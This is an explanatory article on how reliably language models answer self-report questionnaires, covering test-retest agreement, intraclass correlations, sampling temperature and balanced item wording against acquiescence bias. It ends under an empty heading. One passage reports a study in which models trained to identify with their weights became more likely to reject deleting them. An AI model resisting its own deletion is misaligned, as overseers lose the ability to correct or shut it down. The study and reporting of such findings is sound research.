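# Reliability of self-report questionnaires for non-human respondents: repeat agreement, response bias and balanced item wording

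## Self-report questionnaires and how a language model answers one

A self-report questionnaire is a list of statements or questions that respondents answer about themselves, usually by picking a point on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Psychologists developed them to measure traits they cannot observe directly, such as how outgoing or anxious someone tends to be. Since about 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Language models are the non-human respondents here because they answer for themselves, while human observers fill in questionnaires about animals. A model's scores are reliable to the extent that they reflect something lasting about the model rather than the wording, the format or chance.

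### A four-item scale, scored by hand

Each statement or question is an item, and a group of items aimed at the same property is a scale. The property is a trait, written θ: a lasting disposition that the scale's authors suppose the respondent to have. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, a public collection of personality items, includes a measure of extraversion with just four of them. Two are forward-keyed items, on which agreement means more of the trait. The other two are reverse-keyed, so agreement means less. Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, on five levels. Suppose someone answers like this:

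| Item | Keying | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | Neither inaccurate nor accurate | 3 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | Moderately accurate | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | Very inaccurate | 5 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | Moderately inaccurate | 4 |

The IPIP scoring rule assigns 1 to "Very Inaccurate" and 5 to "Very Accurate" on forward-keyed items. The scores are reversed for reverse-keyed items, so a raw answer x becomes 6 − x. The total is 16, on a range from 4 to 20. Many studies report the average per item instead, which is 4.0 here. A respondent who chose "Moderately Accurate" for all four items would score 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, the midpoint of the range, because with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items (balanced keying), a habit of agreeing cancels out.

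### Reliability and validity

Test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T, roughly the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions, and an error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between respondents. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* writes it as

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

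Reliability is calculated from the variance across respondents, so it describes a scale as used with a particular group. If true scores in a group have a variance of 7.5 and errors have a variance of 2.5, reliability is 0.75. In a more uniform group, with a true-score variance of 2.5 and the same error variance, reliability drops to 0.5 even if respondents answer just as carefully. Chat assistants with similar training may well be a more uniform group of this kind.

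Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. One way is to give the questionnaire again later and see whether the scores agree, which is test-retest reliability. For the extraversion scale above, IPIP lists a one-year correlation of .75 in humans. (The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses such agreement as a ratio of variances.)

The other common way needs only one sitting. Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale rise and fall together, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. With k items and a mean correlation r between pairs of items,

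α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula for alpha follows from assuming that each item score is the respondent's true score plus an independent error, of the same typical size for every item. Adding up k items multiplies the variance of the true part by k², because the same true score is counted k times, but multiplies the error variance only by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The true part therefore makes up a larger share of the total variance as items are added, and that share is alpha. *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* (Heo, Kim and Faith, 2015) shows that, under these assumptions, alpha equals both the reliability and the test-retest correlation. When the items are not interchangeable in this way, alpha is a lower bound on reliability.

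For the four extraversion items, IPIP gives an alpha of .77 in humans. Solving the formula for r, the mean correlation between items, gives about .46. Length alone also raises alpha. With r at only .2, four items yield .50 and twenty yield .83. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha without measuring any single thing, as *Psychometric evaluation of the PROMIS® Depression Item Bank* warns. When the respondent is a language model, independence of the errors is the more fragile assumption. If something other than the trait pushes all the answers the same way, the items correlate, and this raises alpha just as a shared trait would.

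A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure, and a reliable score can still be invalid. If some developers train their models more strictly than others to deny having feelings, a scale of emotional distress could rank those models in the same order month after month, with excellent reliability, while measuring how strict the training was. Items like the ones in the table also have a more basic problem, since a language model has never been to a party. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this problem construct equivalence in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field. A word like "extraversion" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person, and researchers have to test that it does before they compare scores.

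### From prompt to score

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Developers first train the model to continue ordinary text, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

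To administer a questionnaire to a language model, a researcher writes it into a prompt, the text that the model continues. The template in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) casts the model as a survey participant with a given persona, adds the questionnaire's instructions, lists the permitted answers and prescribes an output format. Human respondents also read instructions, but they exist before reading them. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that a model's persona is defined in the same prompt as the questions, so the instrument and the respondent are partly the same text.

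Suppose that when the model is about to answer, it gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of .05, .10, .15, .50 and .20. If the software draws an answer at random in proportion to these probabilities, it gives 4 half the time. The researcher can change how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the chance of a 4 rises to 77%, and at T = 2 it falls to 34%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable option, which here is 4. Ten identical answers at temperature zero are therefore almost guaranteed by the setting, and they don't show how probable the other options were.

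The researcher can also read the probabilities directly instead of drawing answers, which gives an average answer of 3.7 in this example. Schwager and colleagues use this method, which requires access to the probabilities. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German text, excluded from its statistical comparisons any condition in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the experimenters closed the reasoning block while it was still empty, so that the next word had to be the answer. This makes the models comparable, but it measures them in a state that few users encounter.

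The same language model can look erratic or fairly steady depending on the method used to get its answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of getting a closed answer, using 32 million simulated political survey responses from ten models. Some methods read token probabilities, some restrict the output to the permitted options, and some let the model write freely and then classify its own text. They also checked whether a model's answers stayed the same when the options appeared in reverse order, or as letters instead of full text. Among the largest models, agreement was .27 for first-token probabilities, .74 for restricted choice and .76 for free text with classification, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models were predicting the answers of particular people, though, so the figures may not apply to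 questions that a model answers about itself.

Studies also differ in whether the model's context includes its earlier answers. A fresh context is a new conversation and includes none of them. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, give every item its own fresh context. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) uses a running context, in which each answer depends on all the previous questions and answers; the procedure assigns the first answer at random and lets the rest follow from it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, put all the statements of a scale into one prompt and shuffle their order between runs, a run being one administration to a model. A running context lets the model match its later answers to its earlier ones. This kind of shared influence breaks the independence that alpha depends on, so an alpha from a running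 context is hard to compare with one from fresh contexts.

Sometimes the model declines to answer. Post-training often discourages claims about feelings or opinions, so refusals cluster on the items that welfare researchers care about most, and dropping those items changes what the scale covers. Huang and colleagues try to prevent refusals by telling the model that it can only reply with numbers. The *R.U.Psycho?* template includes an instruction to choose the nearest option if none is correct. Both instructions fill gaps in the data, but the resulting scores don't distinguish a considered 3 from a 3 given by a model that would otherwise have declined.

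### Who uses the scores

Researchers most often give language models self-report questionnaires to produce a personality profile. Huang and colleagues built PsychoBench, a set of thirteen scales from clinical psychology, and gave it to five models. GPT-4 averaged 4.7 out of 5 on conscientiousness and 1.6 on neuroticism. The human comparison group averaged 3.5 and 3.3, but it consisted of 1,221 young people in three Chinese provinces, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 is more conscientious than humans in general.

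Safety researchers hope that a model's description of itself will predict what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), for example, tested whether self-reports predict harmful behaviour. Plisiecki and colleagues note that the answers also influence public understanding of AI and debates about model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. Researchers ask models whether they feel anxious, enjoy their work or would mind being shut down, and some treat the replies as possible evidence about moral status.

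Social scientists also use models as stand-ins for human participants. Ahnert and colleagues gave models a description of a real survey respondent and asked for that person's vote, which could be checked against what the person told the survey. No such record exists for a model's own anxiety, so claims about it depend more on evidence of reliability. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, likewise makes the required evidence depend on the claim. A researcher who uses a model for a one-off job, such as writing test materials, need not show test-retest agreement. One who attributes a stable pattern to the model must show test-retest agreement, agreement between parallel forms (different wordings of a scale for the same trait) and internal consistency, and must still establish validity.

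Researchers have been giving self-report questionnaires to language models for only a few years. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) presented questionnaire statements one at a time as the opening of a text, collected repeated continuations, and used a second model to convert them into scores from 1 to 5, because asking for a multiple-choice answer did not work with free text generation. By 2023 chat models could reply with a number, and PsychoBench is typical of the studies that followed. Later studies questioned the method. Ye and colleagues found that models often reach alphas above .8 on personality tests but answer inconsistently when prompts are reworded. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire scores with the probabilities that models assign to replies in realistic situations. In 2026 Lin described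 many published findings as "measurement phantoms", statistical artifacts mistaken for psychological findings, and Schwager and colleagues began to measure how much of the variation in answers comes from the prompt. Other researchers started writing new items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) follows design principles for non-human respondents, including avoiding self-deprecating statements, since models uniformly disagree with them.

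### Model, instance and persona

Unlike a questionnaire filled in by a person, one answered by a language model has at least three possible respondents: the model, an instance and a persona. *The Artificial Self* treats all three as coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. The model is the trained network, which has the same numerical weights in every conversation. An instance is one conversation, including the text that has built up in it. A persona is the character that the model presents, which can recur across many conversations and which a prompt can replace within one.

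The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours something close to the instance, a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation thread. Keeling and Street (2026) use the word "characters" for the person-like things that models simulate, and discuss whether these have minds or exist only in the user's imagination. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) adds other possible referents for a model's "I", including the whole family of related models and the goal the system pursues.

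Most users meet the Assistant, the helpful persona that post-training instils, but a post-trained model does not always respond as this persona. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes one that, in ordinary question-and-answer form, calls itself an AI language model without human consciousness. When the experimenters asked it for a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

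A researcher can treat the model, the instance or the persona as the respondent, and this choice determines what a set of scores measures. If one model answers the extraversion scale in ten fresh contexts, the scores can be treated as ten measurements of the model or as one measurement of each of ten instances. They are ten measurements of one persona only if the same character answered every time.

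## What repeating a questionnaire measures when the respondent keeps no memory

The most direct way to check whether a questionnaire gives reliable scores is to give it again. When people retake a questionnaire, their memory of their first answers can affect their second. A language model in a fresh context has no record of its earlier answers, so researchers can repeat a questionnaire under identical conditions as often as they like. This solves an old problem in measurement theory, but it also makes it unclear who or what the repeated scores describe.

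### Washing Mr Brown's brain

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E, so X = T + E. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook is the standard statement of the theory, define a respondent's true score as the expected value of X over independent repetitions of the same test. Because E is defined as X − T, errors average zero over those repetitions for any respondent.

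People can't give independent answers to a repeated question, because they remember their earlier answers, think the matter over and get bored. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he supports the United Nations, erases his memory of being asked, and repeats this many times. Mr Brown is unsure what he thinks, so his answers vary. The proportion of favourable answers is his true score.

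Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, objects that this definition makes the theory impossible to contradict. Psychologists took the idea of error from astronomy, where people actually measure a planet's position many times. There, the claim that errors cancel out is an assumption that could be false. Lord and Novick make it true by definition, for a series of measurements that nobody can carry out.

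Borsboom also argues that a true score differs from the property the test is meant to measure. Suppose a test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it, and a positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0. A patient with the disease then has a true score of .80, even though the patient fully has the disease. Even an absurd test has true scores. Borsboom invents one that asks people whether they would like to be military leaders and whether they are over six feet tall, gives them a sum to work out, and multiplies their total score by the number of letters in their name. Its scores would probably be highly reliable. Borsboom concludes that the true score is a fiction that has meaning only in relation to a particular test.

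### What lasts from one fresh context to the next

The first objection is much weaker for a language model, because the imagined experiment is easy to run. If the weights, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, each fresh context gives an independent draw from the same probabilities. The model in the earlier example gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of .05, .10, .15, .50 and .20, so its true score on that item is 3.7 and its error variance is 1.11. A researcher who can read the probabilities can calculate both without sampling any answers. The average score on a hundred such items, each asked in its own fresh context, would have an error variance of about .01.

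The second objection still stands. The model's true score on the item is 3.4 at temperature 2 and 4 at temperature zero, although the network is the same. A true score therefore belongs to the combination of a model, a prompt and a set of sampling settings, and calling it a trait of the model requires a further argument.

It is also hard to say whose true score this is. Borsboom mentions William Rozeboom's variant of the thought experiment, in which the researcher makes many replicas of each person and tests each replica once. Testing a thousand replicas of Mr Brown once each is clearly different from testing him a thousand times. Giving a language model the questionnaire a thousand times fits both descriptions, depending on whether the respondent is the model or the instance.

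Mr Brown keeps his upbringing, habits and body when his brain is washed, so it seems natural to say that his answers describe something about him. A language model keeps its weights between fresh contexts, and the researcher sends the same prompt each time. If the weights and prompt produce the same persona in every conversation, the persona also returns.

Treating the instance as the respondent causes more trouble, because wiping the context removes what made it that instance. A researcher could instead preserve the instance's history by saving a conversation and drawing several answers from the same point, keeping each answer out of the others' context. But it is debatable whether those answers would all come from one respondent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* uses a definition of the instance under which even a replay of the same context is a different individual.

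### The intraclass correlation

Suppose a researcher gives a questionnaire k times to each of several models. T is now a model's long-run average, and E is how far one run strays from it. Two runs of the same model share T but have separate errors, so the covariance between them is var(T), the variance between models. Each run on its own has a variance of var(T) + var(E). The correlation between two runs of the same model is therefore

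ICC = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

This is the intraclass correlation, and it has the same form as reliability. (The generalisability coefficient extends the idea to variation between instruments as well as runs.)

To estimate the variance within models, the researcher calculates the variance among each model's runs and averages over models. Call the result MSW. The variance between models needs a correction, because a model's average over k runs still contains some error, with a variance of var(E)/k. Let MSB be k times the variance of the models' averages. Its expected value is k·var(T) + var(E), so subtracting MSW and dividing by k gives an estimate of var(T). Putting the two estimates into the formula gives

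ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSW)

This one-way form suits interchangeable runs, such as fresh contexts with an identical prompt, because the third run of one model has no particular connection to the third run of another. If a researcher uses one wording for every model's first run and a different wording for the second, or leaves six months between the runs, some of the variation within models comes from a shift that all the models share.

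*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) gives two more forms for this situation. The absolute-agreement form counts a shared shift as error, and the consistency form excludes it. For example, if three models score 2, 3 and 4 with the first wording and 3, 4 and 5 with the second, their ranking stays the same but every score rises by one point. The table shows the three forms for these scores and for Shrout and Fleiss's example of four judges rating six targets. MSC is the mean square between conditions (here, wordings), MSR is the mean square left after removing differences between models and between conditions, and n is the number of models.

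| Form | Formula | Three models | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSW) | .60 | .17 |
| Absolute agreement | (MSB − MSR) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSR + k·(MSC − MSR)/n) | .67 | .29 |
| Consistency | (MSB − MSR) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSR) | 1.00 | .71 |

With the judges' data, a researcher could report anything from .17 to .71 without an arithmetic error, depending on the form used. Shrout and Fleiss complain that researchers often don't say which form they used. The choice should depend on what the scores are for. Someone who plans to act when a model's distress score passes 4 needs absolute agreement, but consistency is enough for someone who only wants to know which model scores highest.

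Koo and Li (2016) proposed verbal labels for ICC values. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* reports them as poor below .50, moderate from .50 to .75, good from .75 to .90 and excellent above .90. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, these labels apply to studies with at least 30 varied targets and at least three raters, and researchers should judge by the 95% confidence interval because the estimate alone may be far off. There is no standard acceptable ICC value, and .75 already counts as excellent under another set of labels.

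Studies of language models can easily fail to meet these conditions. PsychoBench, for instance, compared only five models. If five models each had three runs and the estimated one-way ICC was .90, the formula in Shrout and Fleiss would give a confidence interval from .64 to .99, which spans Koo and Li's labels from moderate to excellent.

### Equally steady models with different reliabilities

Suppose two research groups use the same five-point scale, and every model they test has a within-model variance of 0.01, so a typical run lands about a tenth of a point from the model's average. The first group tests a varied set of models, with a between-model variance of 0.25. Its ICC is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The second group tests models that resemble each other, with a between-model variance of 0.01, and its ICC is 0.01/0.02, or 0.50. By Koo and Li's labels, the first result is excellent and the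 second is on the border between poor and moderate, even though the models are equally steady in both studies.

Statisticians call this restriction of range. A low ICC among similarly trained chat assistants may only mean that they have similar scores.

A single outlying model can also make the questionnaire look highly reliable. If ten models from the second group are joined by an eleventh whose average lies two points away from theirs, perhaps because it is too small to follow the instructions, the between-model variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.37, and the ICC rises from 0.50 to 0.97.

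An ICC therefore means little without the within-model variance. The ICC indicates how well a scale can tell these particular models apart, but the within-model variance is needed to judge how much a model's score would change in the next conversation.

Averaging over runs also raises reliability. If the true-score variance and the error variance of a single run are both 0.01, the average of ten runs has an error variance of 0.001 and a reliability of 0.91. This is a sound way to find a model's long-run average, though users see only single conversations. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or adding runs until the 95% confidence interval for the mean score extends no more than 0.2 points either side on a five-point scale. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, reaching that interval takes about 25 runs.

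### Agreement that comes from the set-up

At temperature zero, var(E) is close to zero, so the ICC is close to 1 for any group of models whose scores differ at all. Small differences between runs can remain, which Lin attributes to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in the provider's infrastructure. Neither is related to a trait. Some research software also saves replies and returns the saved one when it receives an identical query, which produces perfect agreement at any temperature.

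A study of a single model has no between-respondent variance. Borsboom points out that, by definition, a test's reliability for any one individual is zero. Researchers with one model can report how much its runs vary, but to calculate an ICC they have to treat something else as the respondents, such as personas assigned by prompt. A high ICC then shows that the model plays the personas distinctly and repeatably, but it is not evidence about the model's own traits. Lin warns that a statistical test that counts twenty runs of one model as twenty participants will find effects too easily.

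When people retake a personality test after a year, agreement suggests that the trait has lasted, because they have had plenty of opportunity to change. A fixed model version has the same weights after a year as after a minute, so spacing out the runs adds almost nothing. Agreement between runs on one afternoon is also no evidence about the answers months later, when the provider may have replaced the version.

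Providers can update a model without changing its name. Lin cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), who found that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed substantially differently on several benchmark tasks. Lin recommends that researchers request an exact, dated version and record when they queried it. They should also use the programming interface instead of the chat website, where stored memories or custom instructions can enter the context. These precautions make a study repeatable but limit it to one version. The name ChatGPT covers many versions, so only a retest across updates can address whether ChatGPT has a stable temperament. Absolute agreement is the appropriate measure for that retest, because an update could shift every score without changing the ranking.

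### Whether agreement is evidence of a self

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between runs to measure self-image. The benchmark covers 15 cognitive functions, and one of its tasks uses the security questions that websites ask to verify a user. Li and colleagues removed questions that presuppose a human life and kept 52, mostly about preferences such as a favourite flower. Eighteen models answered each question ten times in independent sessions. The score is Simpson's index, the sum of the squared shares of each different answer. Ten roses give 1, seven roses and three tulips give .58, and ten different flowers give .10. Li and colleagues take high consistency as a sign that the model maintains a coherent self-image, and high variability as a sign that its persona is arbitrary and depends on the session.

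The index depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives "rose" a probability of 60% and two other flowers 20% each. Over many askings, its index would be .44 at temperature 1, .54 at temperature 0.7 (the setting that Li and colleagues used for models without a reasoning stage) and 1 at temperature zero. It would be strange if changing the temperature made a self-image more coherent. The index also doesn't measure differences between models. If every model said "rose" every time, all of them would score as having a perfect self-image, but the simplest explanation would be that roses are common in text about favourite flowers.

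Across the eighteen models, self-image scores correlated negatively with overall awareness scores. Li and colleagues infer that current training leaves self-image underdeveloped while most other functions improve. The result could equally mean that the task measures something other than self-awareness. The interpretation matters because Li and colleagues also suggest using self-image as a warning indicator in safety reviews.

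Low scores are no easier to interpret than high ones. This task has no human baseline because Li and colleagues considered it unsuitable for humans. A person without a settled favourite flower might well name several if their memory were erased between askings, just as Mr Brown wavers about the United Nations, and nobody would conclude that Mr Brown has no self. People are also consistent partly because they remember their earlier answers, which a model can't do in fresh contexts. Varied answers are decent evidence that a model has no favourite flower, but weak evidence about whether it has a self. If each instance is a separate respondent, they may only show that ten respondents have different tastes.

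Lin is more cautious about what agreement shows. In a worked example on "LLM selfhood", he renames the property "self-referential response consistency" and measures it with forced choices. In one, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to the physics, a metaphor or a film. The model must choose whether to answer directly, list the interpretations, ask which one the user meant, or cover them all briefly. Lin proposes testing for agreement across sessions and paraphrases, and for internal consistency. He writes that even stable answers may reflect "stable generation policies" or regularities in the training data.

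A respondent doesn't need a self to give the same answers each time. A printed card that reads "My favourite flower is the rose" has the same words on it every time it is read. But a model that did have a self with settled preferences would presumably also have a stable policy for answering questions about them. Repeating the questionnaire therefore cannot show whether a model with a stable policy has a self.

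A third reading, associated with the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, is that the model is playing a role. An actor playing Hamlet describes Hamlet's mother the same way every night, but the audience doesn't take this as information about the actor's own family. On this view, answers should be stable within a role and change when the role does. The model in *Who Put the I in AI?* fits this pattern, since it presented itself as an AI when it answered questions and nearly always as a human in its diary. A researcher who repeated only one of these formats could find high agreement and miss the difference between them. Li and colleagues thought that a model tuned for role-play might do better on the self-image task, but the one they tried followed instructions too poorly to test.

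The scores can still be meaningful under the role-play reading. If post-training brings back the same character in nearly every conversation, that character is a reasonable candidate for the lasting respondent, and a questionnaire could measure its traits reliably. David Chalmers's view instead ties the respondent to the memory of a single conversation thread. Agreement between fresh contexts is then agreement between many short-lived respondents, which are alike because they share an origin, as identical twins do, but are not one lasting individual.

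Training can easily change a consistent self-description, as an experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* shows. The experimenters told five open-weight models that an identical deployment was running in a separate environment, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the responses were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to. Versions trained to identify with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, those trained to identify with their preferences 83%, and those trained to identify with a single running instance never. The uniformity of the original answers is therefore poor evidence that the models had discovered something about themselves.

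The training also made versions that identified with their weights 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, even though the experimenters had kept preferences and intentions out of the training dialogues. A stable self-description can therefore matter for safety, whether or not it describes an actual self.

Perfect agreement can also come from choosing the same number for every item, which is much simpler than having a self, a policy about oneself or a role. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them did this, even on items with opposite meanings. If one such model always answers 3 and another always answers 4, then on a scale where agreeing with any item means more of the trait, their scores will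 differ but never change, so the ICC will be 1. Adding items on which agreement means less of the trait would expose the problem, but more repetitions would not.

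## How balanced item wording separates a trait from a habit of agreeing

Reverse-keyed items expose a model that gives the same answer to everything. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a literature review, reports that Rensis Likert, the psychologist behind the "Likert scale", proposed in 1932 that half the items should express the opposite attitude to the other half. A respondent with a definite attitude then has to agree with one half and disagree with the other, while one who agrees out of habit will agree with both.

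### The measurement model

Meyer and colleagues, who applied this idea to their 56 models, write a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait expressed on the same scale, and ε is random error. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The term b is the directional response bias, which moves every answer toward agreement (acquiescence) when positive and toward disagreement when negative.

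For a forward item the equation simplifies to x = θ + b + ε, and for a reverse item to x = 2m − θ + b + ε. The trait changes sign between the two and the bias does not. Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average raw answer to the reverse items, before anyone flips them. With enough items the errors average out, which leaves

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ:

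θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose two models each average 4.2 on the forward items of a five-point scale. On the reverse items, Model A averages 1.8 and Model B averages 4.2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mean, F | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Raw reverse mean, R | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Trait, θ | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Bias, b | 0 | 1.2 |
| Score on an all-forward scale | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Score on an all-reverse scale, after flipping | 4.2 | 1.8 |
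| Score on a balanced scale | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The two models get similar scores on an all-forward scale. On an all-reverse scale, Model B scores near the opposite end of the trait, even though it answers in the same way.

The balanced score comes out right because flipping a reverse answer turns it into 2m − R = θ − b, and the two halves then carry the bias with opposite signs. If a share p of the items are reverse-keyed, the score is

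(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

Agreement bias adds to a scale's score in full when none of the items are reverse-worded, and cancels out when half of them are. A small imbalance leaves little bias. The neuroticism scale in the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so a tenth of the bias remains. A ten-item scale with two reverse items keeps 60% of it.

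Model B's balanced score of 3.0 is easy to misread because a model that considered every item and really was in the middle would also score 3.0, with F and R both at 3. Only b distinguishes the two models, so researchers should report it next to the score.

### Finding out what a group of respondents differ in

With many respondents, a researcher can estimate whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences between them. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with a high F have a low R. If they differ only in bias, those with a high F also have a high R. The covariance captures this:

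Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = var(b) − var(θ)

A positive covariance therefore means that bias varies more than the trait does. If trait and bias are independent, F and R both have a variance of var(θ) + var(b), and their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by that sum. Rearranging gives the share of the systematic variance that comes from bias:

var(b) / (var(θ) + var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −.8 implies a bias share of 10%, a correlation of zero implies half, and +.6 implies 80%.

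Estimating the share requires some assumptions that interpreting the covariance does not. If respondents with more of the trait also tend to agree more, the cross-terms in the covariance cancel, so its sign still shows whether the trait or the habit of agreeing has the larger variance. But F then has a larger variance than R, and the formula for the share exaggerates whichever component dominates. Comparing the variances of F and R is an easy way to check for this problem.

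The forward and reverse items must also measure the trait equally well. Suppose var(θ) is 1 and var(b) is 0.25, so that the true bias share is 20%, but the reverse items respond to the trait only 40% as strongly as the forward ones. The correlation is then about −.21 and the formula gives a bias share of 40%, because poor reverse items look like bias. This worry is realistic, since *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study that reworded negative items positively and found intraclass correlations of only .35 to .76 between the two versions. Unequal variances would reveal the problem in this example too, since F has a variance of 1.25 and R has a variance of 0.41.

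Random error pulls ρ toward zero and therefore the share toward one half. This effect was negligible for Meyer and colleagues, who had at least 24 items in each direction per trait, but it could be large on a scale with two items in each direction.

Even when every assumption holds, a high bias share can reflect small differences in the trait rather than a strong bias. If b has a variance of 0.1 in each of two groups, a typical respondent's habit shifts answers by about a third of a point in both. If the trait has a variance of 0.9 in the first group and 0.025 in the second, the bias share is 10% in the first and 80% in the second, although respondents in the second are no more prone to agree. The same restriction of range can lower an ICC among similarly trained chat assistants. A report of the bias share should therefore include the variance of b.

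### Why alpha rises in one scale and falls in the other

Cronbach's alpha depends on how strongly items correlate, whatever causes the correlation. Suppose the trait contributes 0.1 to each item's variance, bias contributes 0.5 and error contributes 0.4. These add up to 1, so the covariance between two items is also their correlation.

When all items on a scale are worded forward, any two items share both the trait and the bias, and they correlate at .6. Ten such items have an alpha of .94, which most researchers would call excellent, even though the trait accounts for only 16% of the variance in the scale's scores.

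On a balanced scale, after flipping, two items with the same keying still correlate at .6. A forward item and a reverse item now carry the bias with opposite signs, so they correlate at .1 − .5 = −.4. In general, the average covariance between n items on a balanced scale is

var(θ) − var(b)/(n − 1)

For ten items this is .04, and alpha drops to .32. If respondents didn't differ on the trait at all, both the average and alpha would be negative. A negative alpha makes no sense as a share of variance, but it is a useful warning sign.

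The alpha of .32 is also misleading, because it understates the reliability of the balanced total. Bias cancels out of that total, leaving a trait variance of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.04, so the true reliability is .71. Alpha is lower because its formula treats the disagreement between the forward and reverse items as random error. Averaging each forward item with a flipped reverse item and calculating alpha from the five pairs gives .71. A sharp drop in alpha after adding reverse items shows that bias had been inflating it, but doesn't show that there is no trait.

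In research on humans too, balanced wording can offset agreement in the total score while leaving it in the individual items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* relies on balanced scales to offset agreement in the scores, but its statistical model of the individual items fitted well only with an added acquiescence factor. A common model of this kind, the random intercept model, gives each respondent a single shift, equivalent to b, that applies equally to every item. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* uses this model and warns that it makes sense only for scales with reverse items. If all items are worded forward, no statistical method can separate the shift from the trait without outside information.

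### What balancing leaves in the score

Balancing removes a push that goes the same way on every item. A push that changes direction with the keying goes straight into θ.

Balanced wording does not remove socially desirable responding. On an agreeableness scale, the flattering answer is to agree with the forward items and disagree with the reverse ones. If this adds d to the forward answers and subtracts d from the raw reverse answers, the formula returns a trait score of θ + d and an agreement bias of zero. Model A in the table could have a middling trait level and a d of 1.2 because it has learned which answers sound good. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* found that desirability also tends to push people's answers in the same direction as the trait being measured.

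Some respondents favour the ends of a scale and others the middle, which changes how far their answers fall from the midpoint. A respondent with a θ of 3.6 who stretches those distances by half will average 3.9 on forward items and 2.1 on reverse ones, and the formulas give a θ of 3.9 and no bias. If the respondent halves the distances instead, the formulas give a θ of 3.3. In the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, Messick suggests that people may choose the middle option out of evasiveness, indecision or indifference, or because they have a different idea of what the label covers. Meyer and colleagues leave these tendencies out of their model because estimating them would place further demands on the design of the questionnaire.

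Misreading negations can change b even when a respondent has no habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Suppose a respondent with a θ of 4.2 overlooks the "not" in half of the reverse items. The raw reverse mean rises from 1.8 to 3.0, and the formulas give a θ of 3.6 and a b of 0.6. A respondent with a θ of 1.8 who makes the same mistake gets a θ of 2.4 and a b of −0.6. Misreading therefore resembles yes-saying in high scorers and no-saying in low scorers. To rule this out, a researcher can repeat the analysis using only the reverse items without a negation. Meyer and colleagues did this, and their results barely changed.

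### Negations and opposites

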